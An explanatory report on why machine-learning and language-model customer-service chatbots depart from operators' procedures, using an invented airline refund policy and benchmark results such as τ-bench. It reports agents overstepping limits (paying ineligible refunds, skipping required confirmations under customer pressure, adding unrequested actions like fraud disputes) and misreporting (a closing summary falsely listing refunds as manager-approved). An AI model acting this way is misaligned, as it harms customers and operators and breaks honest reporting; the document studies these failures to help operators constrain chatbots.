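# Why Machine-Learning Chatbots Depart from Business Requirements, and How Developers Constrain Them

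## How a business chatbot chooses its next step

A business chatbot is a program that talks with an organisation's customers in writing or by telephone. Banks, airlines, shops and public bodies use chatbots to answer questions, look up accounts, change bookings and pay refunds. The operator is the organisation that deploys the chatbot and sets its rules. It usually already has a written procedure for its human staff to follow in each of these jobs, and it expects the chatbot to follow it too.

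Whether a chatbot meets business requirements depends largely on the component that chooses its next step. Programmers used to write that component by hand, and many still do, as in telephone menus where callers press 1 for billing. In the late 1990s researchers began to train it on data instead, and in the 2020s operators started to use large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, to make the choice. Learned components handle much more of what customers say, but they can also take a conversation in directions the operator didn't intend.

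Take an invented airline whose chatbot handles refunds. The airline's company policy has four rules:

1. Verify the customer's identity.
2. Look up the booking.
3. Refund only if the airline cancelled the flight, or if the customer cancelled within 24 hours of booking.
4. Get the customer's confirmation before paying.

### The conversation loop

Suppose a customer writes, "You cancelled my flight to Lisbon and I want my money back." *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, a textbook chapter (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021), divides the work of replying among four components. The first interprets the message, labelling it as a refund request and picking out the destination. A state tracker adds those details to a running record of the conversation. The dialogue policy then chooses the next step, perhaps asking for the booking reference, and a generation component puts that step into words.

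The next step can be a sentence or a tool call, which is a request to other software, for example to look up a booking or pay a refund. One message from the customer can set off several steps. Bocklisch, Faulkner and colleagues (2017), in *Rasa*, describe how their open-source toolkit for building chatbots handles this. The policy reads the record and picks an action, which the program logs and executes. The policy then runs again on the updated record until it picks "listen", which gives the turn back to the customer. The conversation path is the whole ordered sequence of questions, statements and tool calls.

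Jurafsky and Martin write the choice itself as a formula:

Âᵢ = argmax P(Aᵢ | Frameᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ₋₁, Uᵢ₋₁)

At each turn, the policy takes the most probable action given the frame (the details collected so far), the chatbot's last action and the user's last message. This simplifies a fuller version that conditions on the entire conversation. The simpler policy is easier to learn because many different conversations end in the same frame, but it loses the steps that led there. If an airline chatbot's frame has no field for "identity verified", the policy may be unable to distinguish a customer who passed the check from one who only typed in a name.

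### Who makes the choice

In a hand-written state machine, the programmer makes every choice in advance. The program is always in one of a fixed set of states, and the programmer lists which states can follow each one. The airline's chatbot could reach "pay refund" only from "customer confirmed", which it could reach only through the eligibility check, and so on back to the identity check. Barring a programming error, it could not pay someone who hadn't passed the identity check. In *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026), Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, who build telephone agents for debt collection, see the design's real strength as letting a compliance officer read every path before any customer calls.

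Problems start when customers say things the programmer didn't plan for. Someone who writes "I booked last night but my sister is ill, can I get the money back, and if not can I at least change the date?" has made two requests and given only half the facts needed for one of them, and the programmer may not have written a rule for that. Jurafsky and Martin note that hand-written rules are precise and can cover enough cases in a narrow domain, but that they are slow and expensive to write and miss some cases. Microsoft's guidance for Copilot Studio, its product for building chatbots, lists similar problems with hand-authored topics: large inventories with overlapping logic, poor handling of ambiguous messages, and heavy upkeep whenever a business rule changes. Microsoft sells the alternative, but builders of rule-based systems have long reported the same problems.

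An intent-based chatbot with a learned dialogue policy still has a fixed list of possible actions, but it learns which one to take. A classifier first assigns each message a user intent, a label such as "cancel booking". In the 2017 version of Rasa, the policy receives this label, the details extracted from the message, the last action, and which fields of the record hold a value, usually for the last three to six states of the conversation. It does not receive the customer's words. The policy learns to assign a probability to every action on the list from example dialogues, which Rasa's developers call stories.

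This gives the chatbot some flexibility. In a restaurant-search demonstration, Bocklisch and colleagues showed the policy asking for whichever details were still missing (cuisine, place, party size, price), although no one had written out every order in which a customer might supply them. Questions about details already supplied received very small but nonzero probabilities. In another session, where a developer was correcting a policy still in training, the user had only said hello. The policy gave a probability of 0.19 to the sensible reply, an offer of help, and 0.03 to searching for restaurants with no search criteria. That search would be harmless, but issuing a refund at the same point would not be. A policy that always takes the top-scoring action will seldom do anything so odd, but the basic design doesn't forbid it, which is why a method from 2008 uses hand-written code to select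 the permitted actions before the learned policy picks one. The operator still controls the wording, since Rasa encouraged developers to write the replies themselves as templates.

A chatbot built on a language model has no fixed list of sentences either. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the customer's messages, and connects the model to tools. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses this setup to test customer-service agents. It gives the model a company policy in ordinary prose, tools for reading and changing a database, and a customer to talk to. At each turn the model produces either a message or a tool call. The operator doesn't have to maintain a separate list of user intents, and the customer can bring up the sister's illness and the date change in the same conversation without anyone having planned for them.

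A drawback of letting the model choose the next step is that it can write any sentence and request any connected tool at any moment. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that because a language model samples its output from a probability distribution, an operator that asks the model what to do next is sampling the order of its own business process. According to the paper, a more capable model doesn't solve this problem, because sampling can't guarantee the right step. That is correct, but an operator choosing between designs also needs to know how often a model actually takes the wrong step, which the argument doesn't address.

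*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that has tried several of these arrangements in the support chatbot for its referral programme. The chatbot began as a dialogue tree, in which classifiers and text patterns selected a branch, and the branch looked up records or returned a prewritten answer. An intermediate version used a language model to recognise requests but kept the fixed branches. In the current version, a single model works in a loop with seven tools. After each result, it either calls another tool or finishes by answering, asking a clarifying question, handing off to a person, or returning the conversation to general routing.

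In an eight-day randomised test, the new chatbot closed 80.8% of conversations without a human member of staff, compared with 63.3% for the bank's existing procedural chatbot. Its customers also came back less often within 48 hours (28.9% against 34.1%). Expert reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the new chatbot's reviewed interactions and in 25.9% of the old one's. A predictable chatbot can follow its path exactly and still give a prewritten answer that doesn't fit the case. However, the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing how the next step is chosen, because the team had also revised the knowledge base and the tools. All seven tools could only read data, so the new chatbot could misinform customers but could not make payments to them.

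Most operators seem unwilling to let the model choose every step. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which looked at many kinds of deployed language-model agents, found predefined workflows in 16 of its 20 case studies. In its wider survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. Microsoft likewise advises developers to let the model plan low-risk work such as answering questions, but to put payments and deletions in a fixed, developer-written sequence that runs without any interpretation by the model. At the airline, the model would talk to the customer and look up the booking, and hand-written code would control the refund.

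### What the customer wants and what the operator wants

User intent, the chatbot's label for what the customer is asking for, can be confused with business intent, which is what the operator wants the chatbot to do and not do. A chatbot can identify the user intent correctly and still violate the business intent. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that understands that a customer wants a loan but approves it without the required risk assessment, which exposes the lender to regulatory and financial risk.

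A company's rules sometimes conflict with helpfulness by design. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to τ-bench, prints the full policies of a fictional airline, shop and telephone company. The airline's policy forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A chatbot that simply tried to be as helpful as possible would break that rule by offering compensation to a stranded passenger who hadn't asked.

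A developer can use business intent only once it becomes business requirements, which are rules specific enough for someone to check whether the chatbot followed them.

| Kind of requirement | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | A debt collector must confirm that it is speaking to the debtor before it mentions the debt. | Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues |
| Eligibility | An airline customer may cancel if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason. | Barres and colleagues |
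| Limit on amounts | Compensation for a cancelled flight is $100 for each passenger. | Barres and colleagues |
| Topics in scope | A telephone company's chatbot deals with technical support, overdue bills, suspended lines and plan options. | Barres and colleagues |
| Required wording | In its first communication, a US debt collector must disclose that it is attempting to collect a debt. | Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues |
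| Hand-off to a person | If the customer has already flown part of the journey, the chatbot must transfer a cancellation request to human staff. | Barres and colleagues |

Some rules are easier for software to enforce than others. In τ-bench, a tool call that names a payment method missing from the customer's profile returns an error, so the software enforces that rule automatically. But the agent must work out from membership level and cabin class how many bags to charge for, and the booking tool accepts whatever number it receives. The airline policy in τ²-bench includes a warning to the agent that the cancellation tool does not check eligibility. The problem is not limited to test environments. In a representative debt-collection procedure that Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues encoded for their own system, only 8 of the 35 constraints were machine-checkable. The model received the other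 27 as prose instructions, and nothing verified that it followed them.

### Three paths through one refund

The invented airline's rules are a shortened version of the τ²-bench policy, except for rule 1, which comes from the shop's policy. Rules 1, 2 and 4 are about the order of steps, and rule 3 is about eligibility.

On one path that obeys the four rules, the customer with the cancelled Lisbon flight asks for a refund. The chatbot asks for the booking reference and a one-time code sent to the customer's phone, and verifies both with a tool call. A second tool call fetches the booking, which shows that the airline cancelled the flight. The chatbot states the amount, $240 to the original card, and asks whether to go ahead. It calls the refund tool only after the customer agrees. Many other paths would also comply. For instance, the customer could break off halfway to ask about baggage, which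 the rules don't cover.

Suppose a different customer bought a ticket three weeks ago and cancelled it yesterday. The chatbot verifies the customer and looks up the booking as before, but neither condition in rule 3 is met. The customer says they have already explained all this and wants the chatbot to stop asking questions and sort it out. The chatbot then calls the refund tool, a wrong action that breaks both rule 3 and rule 4.

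Language models behave like this in tests. *Concordat* (2026) reports tests in which customers pressured an agent that had to get explicit confirmation before changing a booking. The agent broke the rule in 29 of 128 runs with Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, and in 13 of 50 tasks with gpt-4.1, an older model from OpenAI. In one of these failures, a customer who wanted to downgrade a family's flights told the agent to just do it, and the agent created a new booking the customer had never asked for. When customers cooperated, Haiku made every change directly after an explicit yes, so these rates apply to difficult conversations, not typical ones.

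The last path starts from the same ineligible booking. The chatbot correctly declines to call the refund tool, but it tells the customer that the airline refunds any ticket cancelled at least two days before departure, and that a form on the website will get the money back within a week. Every tool call was permitted and the booking database is correct, but the chatbot has misdescribed rule 3, and the customer may well act on the false statement. Hand-written code around the refund tool would have stopped the wrongful payment on the previous path, but it would not have run here because the chatbot never called the tool.

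## Why a learned chatbot departs from what the operator wants

A chatbot handling a refund can depart from the airline's procedure for at least eight reasons, and several can apply at once. Better models reduce some of these problems but do little about those caused by how the operator wrote its rules or connected its tools.

### The training objective has no hard limits

Researchers in the 2000s trained many dialogue policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Paek, in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2006), gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the expected total reward:

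E[Σₜ γᵗRₜ]

Here Rₜ is the reward at turn t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Developers typically set a small penalty for every turn and a large reward or penalty at the end, depending on whether the conversation succeeded. The formula does not forbid any action. Breaking a rule usually earns less reward on average, but sometimes it earns more.

Suppose the airline penalises the chatbot 1 point per turn and 20 points for paying an impostor. The identity check takes two turns, and one customer in a hundred is an impostor. Skipping the check saves 2 points in every conversation and loses 20 points in one conversation in a hundred, an average loss of 0.2 points per conversation. A policy trained well on these penalties would skip the check. The airline could raise the penalty for paying an impostor, but Paek warns that developers almost always set rewards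 by intuition and that a policy's behaviour is very sensitive to them. Correcting one action several turns into a dialogue may mean changing the rewards, the states or the objective.

Language models are trained on a different objective, but it has the same gap. They first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in very large amounts of text, which favours plausible text. Developers then train them further on people's ratings or on completed tasks, which favours success on average. "I've refunded that for you" is a plausible reply to an upset customer whether or not rule 3 allows the refund.

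### The chatbot misreads the customer

"My flight was cancelled" can mean that the airline cancelled it or that the customer did, and rule 3 treats the two cases differently. A chatbot that guesses wrong may carry out every remaining step correctly for a request the customer didn't make. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tests customer-support agents on this problem. Many of its 668 support tickets come in pairs with the same opening message but different facts behind it, so an agent that assumes the usual case fails at least one of the two.

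Their simulated customers behaved in 14 ways, and those who corrected themselves caused severe failures in every model. At the airline, a customer might give the reference for the Lisbon flight and then say they meant the one to Porto. The chatbot may have already looked up the Lisbon booking and found it eligible for a refund. If the customer agrees to the amount without noticing the route, the chatbot can refund the wrong trip without breaking any of the four rules.

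### It generalises from examples to cases nobody wrote down

Paek points out that a learned policy is optimal only for the data it learned from. Developers could easily miss this because they often trained and tested a policy on the same simulated user, a practice Paek calls "essentially cheating". In earlier work that Paek cites, policies trained on a poor simulated user looked good when tested on that same user but failed on a better one.

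Suppose that every customer who opened with a booking reference in the airline's sample conversations had already logged in. The policy would learn to open the booking as soon as it received a reference. If a stranger who had not logged in later pasted a reference from someone else's email, the policy would do the same, because it had learned from no example in which it should stop.

Leaving one kind of example out of training can make a model break an operator's rules more often. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to work through queues of requests, such as refunds, and withhold the forbidden ones. When the training queues paired each forbidden request with a similar permitted one, IBM's granite-4.2-8B made no forbidden releases in later tests. Without the permitted requests, it avoided violations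 in only 42.1% of test runs, down from 81.8% before training. The same omission did much less harm to two Qwen models from Alibaba, which still ended up safer than before training. An operator would have had trouble predicting this difference from the training examples alone.

### The same input can give different paths

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often it draws an unlikely token. Tian and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B carried out 1 of 192 forbidden requests at a temperature of 0.7 with a cutoff that removed the least likely tokens, and 18 of 192 at a temperature of 1.0 with no cutoff.

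A chatbot can respond differently to the same input even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Servers process requests in changing groups and add numbers in different orders, which slightly changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one is chosen, and the conversations then diverge. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, edited single replies in recorded conversations and replayed the rest at temperature zero. They ran 60 of these edits three times each, and only 43 had the same effect (helping, hurting or making no difference) in all three runs. They had picked edits with large effects in the first run, so randomly selected edits might have had more consistent results.

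*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates consistency of outcomes from consistency of paths. It scores outcome consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. It measures path consistency by comparing which actions the agent took in each run and in what order. The airline needs both measures. If one run checks the customer's identity before opening the booking and another checks it afterwards, both may pay the correct $240, but only one followed the procedure.

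### Conversations that unfold over several turns

Customers rarely give all the facts in one message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects a model's work. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and calling software tools, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

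Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces, with an average drop of 39%. Putting all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list restored performance to 95% of the original, so the rewording did not cause the drop. The drop came mostly from inconsistency. Scores in the models' best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues note in the 2026 conference version that each conversation was scored on its best attempt, which should have favoured the multi-turn format.

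Laban and colleagues traced the failures to models answering before they had enough information, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then building on their own wrong answers. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and lost details from the middle. At the airline, a customer might ask for a refund, name Lisbon, and mention only in the fourth message that they cancelled the flight themselves. A model that assumed in its second reply that the airline had cancelled the flight may carry on with the refund.

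Two turns were enough to produce the effect, which suggests that it comes more from facts arriving in pieces than from the length of the conversation. Lowering the temperature to zero didn't remove it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation, arguing that the models remain capable of the task but misjudge what the user means. They report a method that significantly reduces the loss. The two accounts overlap a good deal, since a premature assumption is also a misreading of what the user means.

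Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, from February 2026, Laban's team found an average drop of 33% in models from GPT-5 onward. Li and colleagues later ran their own version of the test on five models, scoring only the final answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. But DeepSeek V3.2, also newer than GPT-4o, lost 0.211. These are absolute losses, so they aren't directly comparable with the 33%.

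*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that models gave better answers overall when they retrieved documents first, but with every retrieval method they still did worse when the conversation ran over several turns. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 by the second follow-up, although follow-up questions may simply be harder. Training helps more. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained small models to reproduce their own single-message answers when the same facts arrived in pieces, and the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

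All this work concerns facts that the user supplies, so it is only indirect evidence that chatbots follow an operator's instructions less closely as a conversation goes on. A system prompt comes at the start, so a chatbot may retain it better than a detail the customer mentioned halfway through.

### Customers press for exceptions

The operator's rules and the customer's demands reach the model as parts of the same input. Developers train models to give the operator priority, which makes them more likely to follow the operator's rules but does not guarantee it. In the *Concordat* tests, where customers insisted on immediate action, two models skipped a required confirmation about a quarter of the time.

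A customer can also close the chat and try again. Tian and colleagues sent each forbidden request ten times, each time in a new session with nothing misleading in it. Google's Gemma-4-E4B never carried out any of them. Qwen3.5-9B carried out 13.7% of the requests at least once, GLM-4.7-Flash 30.4%, and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade-2 56.2%. At the airline, a customer who was refused a refund on Monday could start five new chats on Tuesday. A human agent would probably see a note on the booking, but the chatbot has no record of the refusal unless the operator gives it one.

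### Earlier cases in the conversation mislead

A model's earlier decisions become part of its input, and even correct ones can lead it to make mistakes. This is the main finding of a November 2026 study by Tian and colleagues, who tested 13 small models as the last check before an irreversible action, such as deleting a file or paying a refund. Each model worked through a queue of ten requests, and the seventh was always one it should not approve. In the refund version, that request was for an amount above the agent's limit, without a manager's approval.

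The researchers varied only the third request, which was an ordinary refund in one version of the queue and a look-alike in the other. The look-alike was also above the limit, but a named manager had approved it, so paying it was correct. Any difference in how the model handled the seventh request therefore came from the third.

| Model | Runs without a violation, after an ordinary request | Runs without a violation, after a look-alike |
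|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 94.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 76.6% |
| granite-4.2-8B | 94.8% | 85.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 100.0% | 99.7% |

All 13 models did worse after the look-alike, but by widely varying amounts. Seed-OSS-36B's drop is based on four violations in 1,536 runs. Each figure comes from the sampling settings that produced that model's largest effect.

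Further experiments suggest that the models repeated their earlier action without checking the new item's status. When the researchers changed the recorded decision on the look-alike from "pay" to "skip", the models became more likely to skip the forbidden item too. The effect was stronger when the amounts were similar. Qwen3.5-4B never paid a forbidden $2,400 refund when no look-alike came before it, but it paid in 13.5% of runs after an approved $210 refund and in 56.2% after an approved $2,150 refund. In one run, Qwen3.5-9B's closing summary listed both large refunds as approved by a manager, though only one was. In the matching run without the look-alike, it had asked whether to refer the refund to a manager. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested.

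These queues were artificial. The prompt did not state the rule the models had to apply, and the researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning. They therefore tested four of the models with reasoning on in τ²-bench's telephone company setting, adding a rule against lifting the suspension of a line whose contract had ended. Nemotron-3.5 broke the rule in 18 of 384 runs after an unrelated change and in 237 of 384 after correctly lifting another suspension. Qwen3.5-9B broke it in 2 and 19 of 768 runs, respectively. The effect also occurs in a customer-service setting, but the study covers only models small enough to run on one graphics processor, and the largest commercial models may be less prone to it.

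For example, the chatbot might correctly refund a mother whose flight the airline cancelled, then wrongly refund her son on the same family booking, who cancelled a similar ticket himself.

### The rules are incomplete, or depend on facts the model can't see

Rule 3 covers cancelled flights but doesn't mention delays or changes, so it doesn't settle what the airline's chatbot should do if the airline moved the flight by nine hours. Different models may treat the change as a cancellation and pay, refuse to pay, or hand the case to a person, and the operator could defend any of these responses.

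*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) searched the τ²-bench airline and shop policies for such gaps and found 17. In one, the airline lets passengers with the cheapest tickets upgrade their cabin but not change their flight, and doesn't address whether they may upgrade first and then change the flight. In another, the policy mentions compensation after "changing or cancelling" a booking. Models usually took this to mean that a passenger who had done neither was owed no compensation. The benchmark's answer key was based on the more generous reading, and in two tasks only 1 of 24 runs matched it.

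Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on ambiguous clauses of this kind. GPT-5, the strongest of the three models Cao studied, succeeded in 32.1% of its runs on those seven tasks and 64.5% on the rest, while the other two models' success rates were only about five percentage points lower on the seven. Cao argues that if the tasks were merely difficult, the strongest model's success rate should have dropped the least. The exact figures are uncertain because each model had only 28 runs on the seven tasks, but readers can check the ambiguous clauses themselves.

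Real policies are probably harder to follow than those in earlier benchmarks. *DRIP-R* (2026) uses a real retailer's policy, spread over several documents, with a reading-difficulty score of 11.89, compared with 7.94 to 9.55 for earlier benchmarks. In *PolicyBank* (2026), a customer whose new office chair arrived broken wants the identical model as a replacement, but the policy refers to exchanges for a "different product option". Sometimes the needed clause is missing. Devanathan and colleagues deleted the decisive parts of two rules and expected agents to leave the affected fields alone or ask a person. Gaps like these caused severe failures in every model tested.

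A chatbot can also break a clear rule because the rule depends on a fact the model never receives. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who, in good faith, asks an assistant to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file, named "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance restricted to personnel staff and managers. The request looks normal and nothing in the file list shows the restriction, so the assistant shares the file.

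Wu and Gong wrote 60 cases of this kind and 60 similar but harmless ones, and removed every sign of the restrictions from what the tools returned. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each committed the violation in 54 to 59 of the risky cases and mishandled 2 to 8 of the harmless ones. Because the deciding facts were hidden on purpose, these rates aren't estimates of how often this happens at work, but they show that capable models rarely guess a restriction they have no sign of. For example, if the airline's fraud team has blocked refunds to a stolen card but the booking tool returns only flights and fares, the chatbot can obey all four rules and still send $240 to a thief.

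### How small error rates add up

If a chatbot makes the right choice at each step with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that a conversation of n steps contains no wrong choice is pⁿ. At 98% per step, this chance is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 for ten steps and 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67 for twenty, so about one in three twenty-step conversations would contain at least one wrong choice.

The repeated requests in the precedent study test whether attempts succeed independently of one another. After a look-alike, Qwen3.5-4B carried out the forbidden request in 58 of 192 runs (about 30%). If ten attempts each carried that risk independently, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. When Tian and colleagues sent each request ten times, using new items, at least one attempt succeeded for only 45% of the items. An average can hide large differences between items. If half the items carried a 60% risk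 and the other half none, the average would still be 30%, but at least one of ten attempts would succeed for only about half the items.

Errors can also be concentrated in a few conversations. Suppose nine conversations in ten are easy and the chatbot makes no errors in them, while in the tenth it gets each step right 80% of the time. It then gets 98% of steps right on average, and about 90% of twenty-step conversations are free of errors. Nearly all the failures affect customers with difficult cases.

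The calculation can also be too optimistic, because accuracy measured on isolated steps leaves out the effect of earlier steps. An operator that tested Qwen3.5-9B only after ordinary requests would find no violations in 99.5% of runs and would miss the drop to 76.6% after a look-alike. Per-step accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for testing whole conversations.

### What a better model fixes

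Better training can reduce misreading, poor generalisation, confusion over several turns, giving in to pressure and the effect of precedents. Tian and colleagues trained eleven of their models on the decisions of a less affected one, and all eleven avoided violations in at least 99.9% of runs after a look-alike, but in two of them the improvement did not carry over to new kinds of task. Consistency has also improved more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Better training also does not remove randomness or the lack of hard limits in the training objective.

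In *Context2Agent Bench*, most failures happened even though the agent already had the rule it needed. But Devanathan and colleagues had people check that each ticket had a single correct outcome, so apart from the clauses they deleted on purpose, the test left out most of the ambiguity that real operators deal with. The result therefore may not mean that operators should mainly wait for better models.

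A better model can't determine which reading of an ambiguous rule the operator intended, or detect a fraud block that no tool reports. The operator has to add the missing sentence to the policy, supply the missing data, or let software enforce the rule. Cao also found two gaps in the shop's policy, but neither caused a failure, because the shop's tools reject a second change to the same order. The maintainers of τ³-bench, a later version, corrected individual airline tasks but left the airline's policy unchanged. Two tasks that depend on the same clause about upgrading and then changing a flight now have opposite correct answers.

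## How often chatbots break procedure in tests

Most published figures on how well chatbots follow company procedures come from τ-bench and its successors. Barres and colleagues maintain these tests at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. The 2024 original covers an airline and an online shop. Sierra added a telephone company in 2025, then a bank and spoken conversations in 2026.

### How τ-bench scores a conversation

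Each task begins with a database of fictional customers and private instructions for a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer. For the invented airline, the instructions might describe the passenger who cancelled too late for a refund, and tell the simulated user to insist that the airline cancelled the flight. The agent under test never sees these instructions and has only the company policy and its database tools. The two models then talk until the simulated user ends the conversation.

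Afterwards, a program compares the resulting database with the one the correct actions would have produced, which the task's author worked out in advance. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent gave the customer certain facts. The passenger above has no right to a refund, so the correct database contains no payment, and an agent that makes one fails. An agent that refuses passes even if it gives the wrong reason.

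This method is cheap to run and needs no person or model to judge the conversation. It accepts any conversation that reaches the correct result. That is fair when the policy leaves the order of steps open, but an agent can skip a required step and still pass.

In the telephone company's tasks, the customer also has tools, such as the settings on their own phone, so the agent must talk the customer through changes it can't make itself.

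### Getting it right every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether a chatbot would handle the same request correctly again tomorrow. Yao and colleagues, who created τ-bench, therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that a chatbot succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. The result is the share of all groups of k trials that contain only successes. The score for the whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

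Suppose the airline's chatbot handles one refund request eight times and succeeds six times. For k = 1, the estimate is 6/8, or 75%. For k = 4, there are 70 ways to pick four trials from eight, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 15/70, or 21%. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power would give 32%, but that method overestimates on average. The observed success rate is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the fourth power magnifies the overestimates more than the underestimates.

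Chatbots with the same average success rate can have very different pass^4 scores. A chatbot that always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 75%, while one with a 75% chance of success on every task scores 32%. An operator can send the tasks that always fail to human staff once it has identified them, but it can't do that if any task may fail.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

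In the 2024 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop's tasks and 35% of the airline's at the first attempt. Its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. Models have since improved greatly. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a progress report from later in 2026, says leading models routinely score above 80% in the airline, shop and telephone settings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has higher scores on two sites that collect published results, with 99.3% on the telephone tasks in LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* and 91.9% on the shop's tasks in AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026). The set-ups behind these scores may differ, and neither score shows how often the model would succeed four times in a row.

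Airline scores are harder to interpret because many of the original tasks were faulty. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 because of problems such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. On the other 26, the most accurate agent on the study's online dashboard, Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, succeeded in 83.1% of runs. Sierra corrected many airline, shop and telephone tasks in March 2026, so older and newer scores aren't strictly comparable.

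The bank setting is much harder than the older ones, which give the agent the whole policy at the start. Here the agent has to find the rules before it can follow them. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes 97 tasks based on 698 documents. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents, and the agent learns of some tools only by reading about them. In March 2026 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting, passed 25.5% of the tasks on the first attempt and 9.3% on all four attempts. With a different way of searching the documents, the same model passed 13.4% on all four attempts.

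Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best first-attempt score was only 39.7%. Some of the failures were breaches of procedure. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise their credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so the increase has to be requested first, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them. In another task, a customer says that the bank has approved a dispute and asks for the money, but the bank's system shows that the dispute is still under review. Many agents paid without checking. Shi and colleagues attribute about 5% of failures to taking steps in the wrong order and about 4% to trusting the customer. Poor searching and unwarranted assumptions were more common, at about 23%.

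Scores on the bank tasks rose quickly after March. In Sierra's later report, GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of the tasks at the first attempt and 20.6% in all four attempts. The report also describes how many models carry out the correct actions and then add an extra one without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. The newest scores come from a separate testing firm, Artificial Analysis, whose *τ³-Banking Benchmark* puts Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%). The best first-attempt score has about doubled since March, though the comparison is rough because the two firms ran their tests separately.

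Voice agents have also improved. Sierra's *τ-voice* uses 278 of the older tasks with the same tools, policies and scoring, but the simulated customer speaks. The software adds accents, background noise and a poor telephone line, and the customer can interrupt. The best score rose from 30% for an OpenAI model from August 2025 to 67% for an xAI model from April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text agents. Barres and colleagues found that the identity check was the most common obstacle. If the agent misheard one letter of a name or a confirmation code, the check failed and so did everything after it. An operator therefore can't assume that a text chatbot's test scores will hold over the telephone.

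### Same request, different steps

Rabanser and colleagues ran each of the 26 airline tasks five times with each of 15 models, setting the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. Their two measures of path consistency run from 0 to 1.

One measure compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, regardless of order. The second counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. For example, the airline's chatbot might verify the customer, look up the booking, ask for confirmation and pay. In another run, it swaps the first two steps. The first measure gives 1 because both runs contain the same actions. The second gives 0.5 because turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in four steps.

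The 13 agents on the dashboard scored between 0.82 and 0.89 for the mix of actions they took, and between 0.70 and 0.79 for the order. They mostly chose the same kinds of action each time but varied the order. This is worrying for a procedure like the airline's, where the agent must check identity first. However, the order score also penalises variation that the policy allows, so a low score is a reason to read the transcripts but doesn't prove a breach.

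The researchers also reworded each task's instructions in five ways without changing the meaning. One agent kept only 74% of its original accuracy. Rewording was often a bigger problem than technical faults such as tool timeouts and errors, which most models handled well. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

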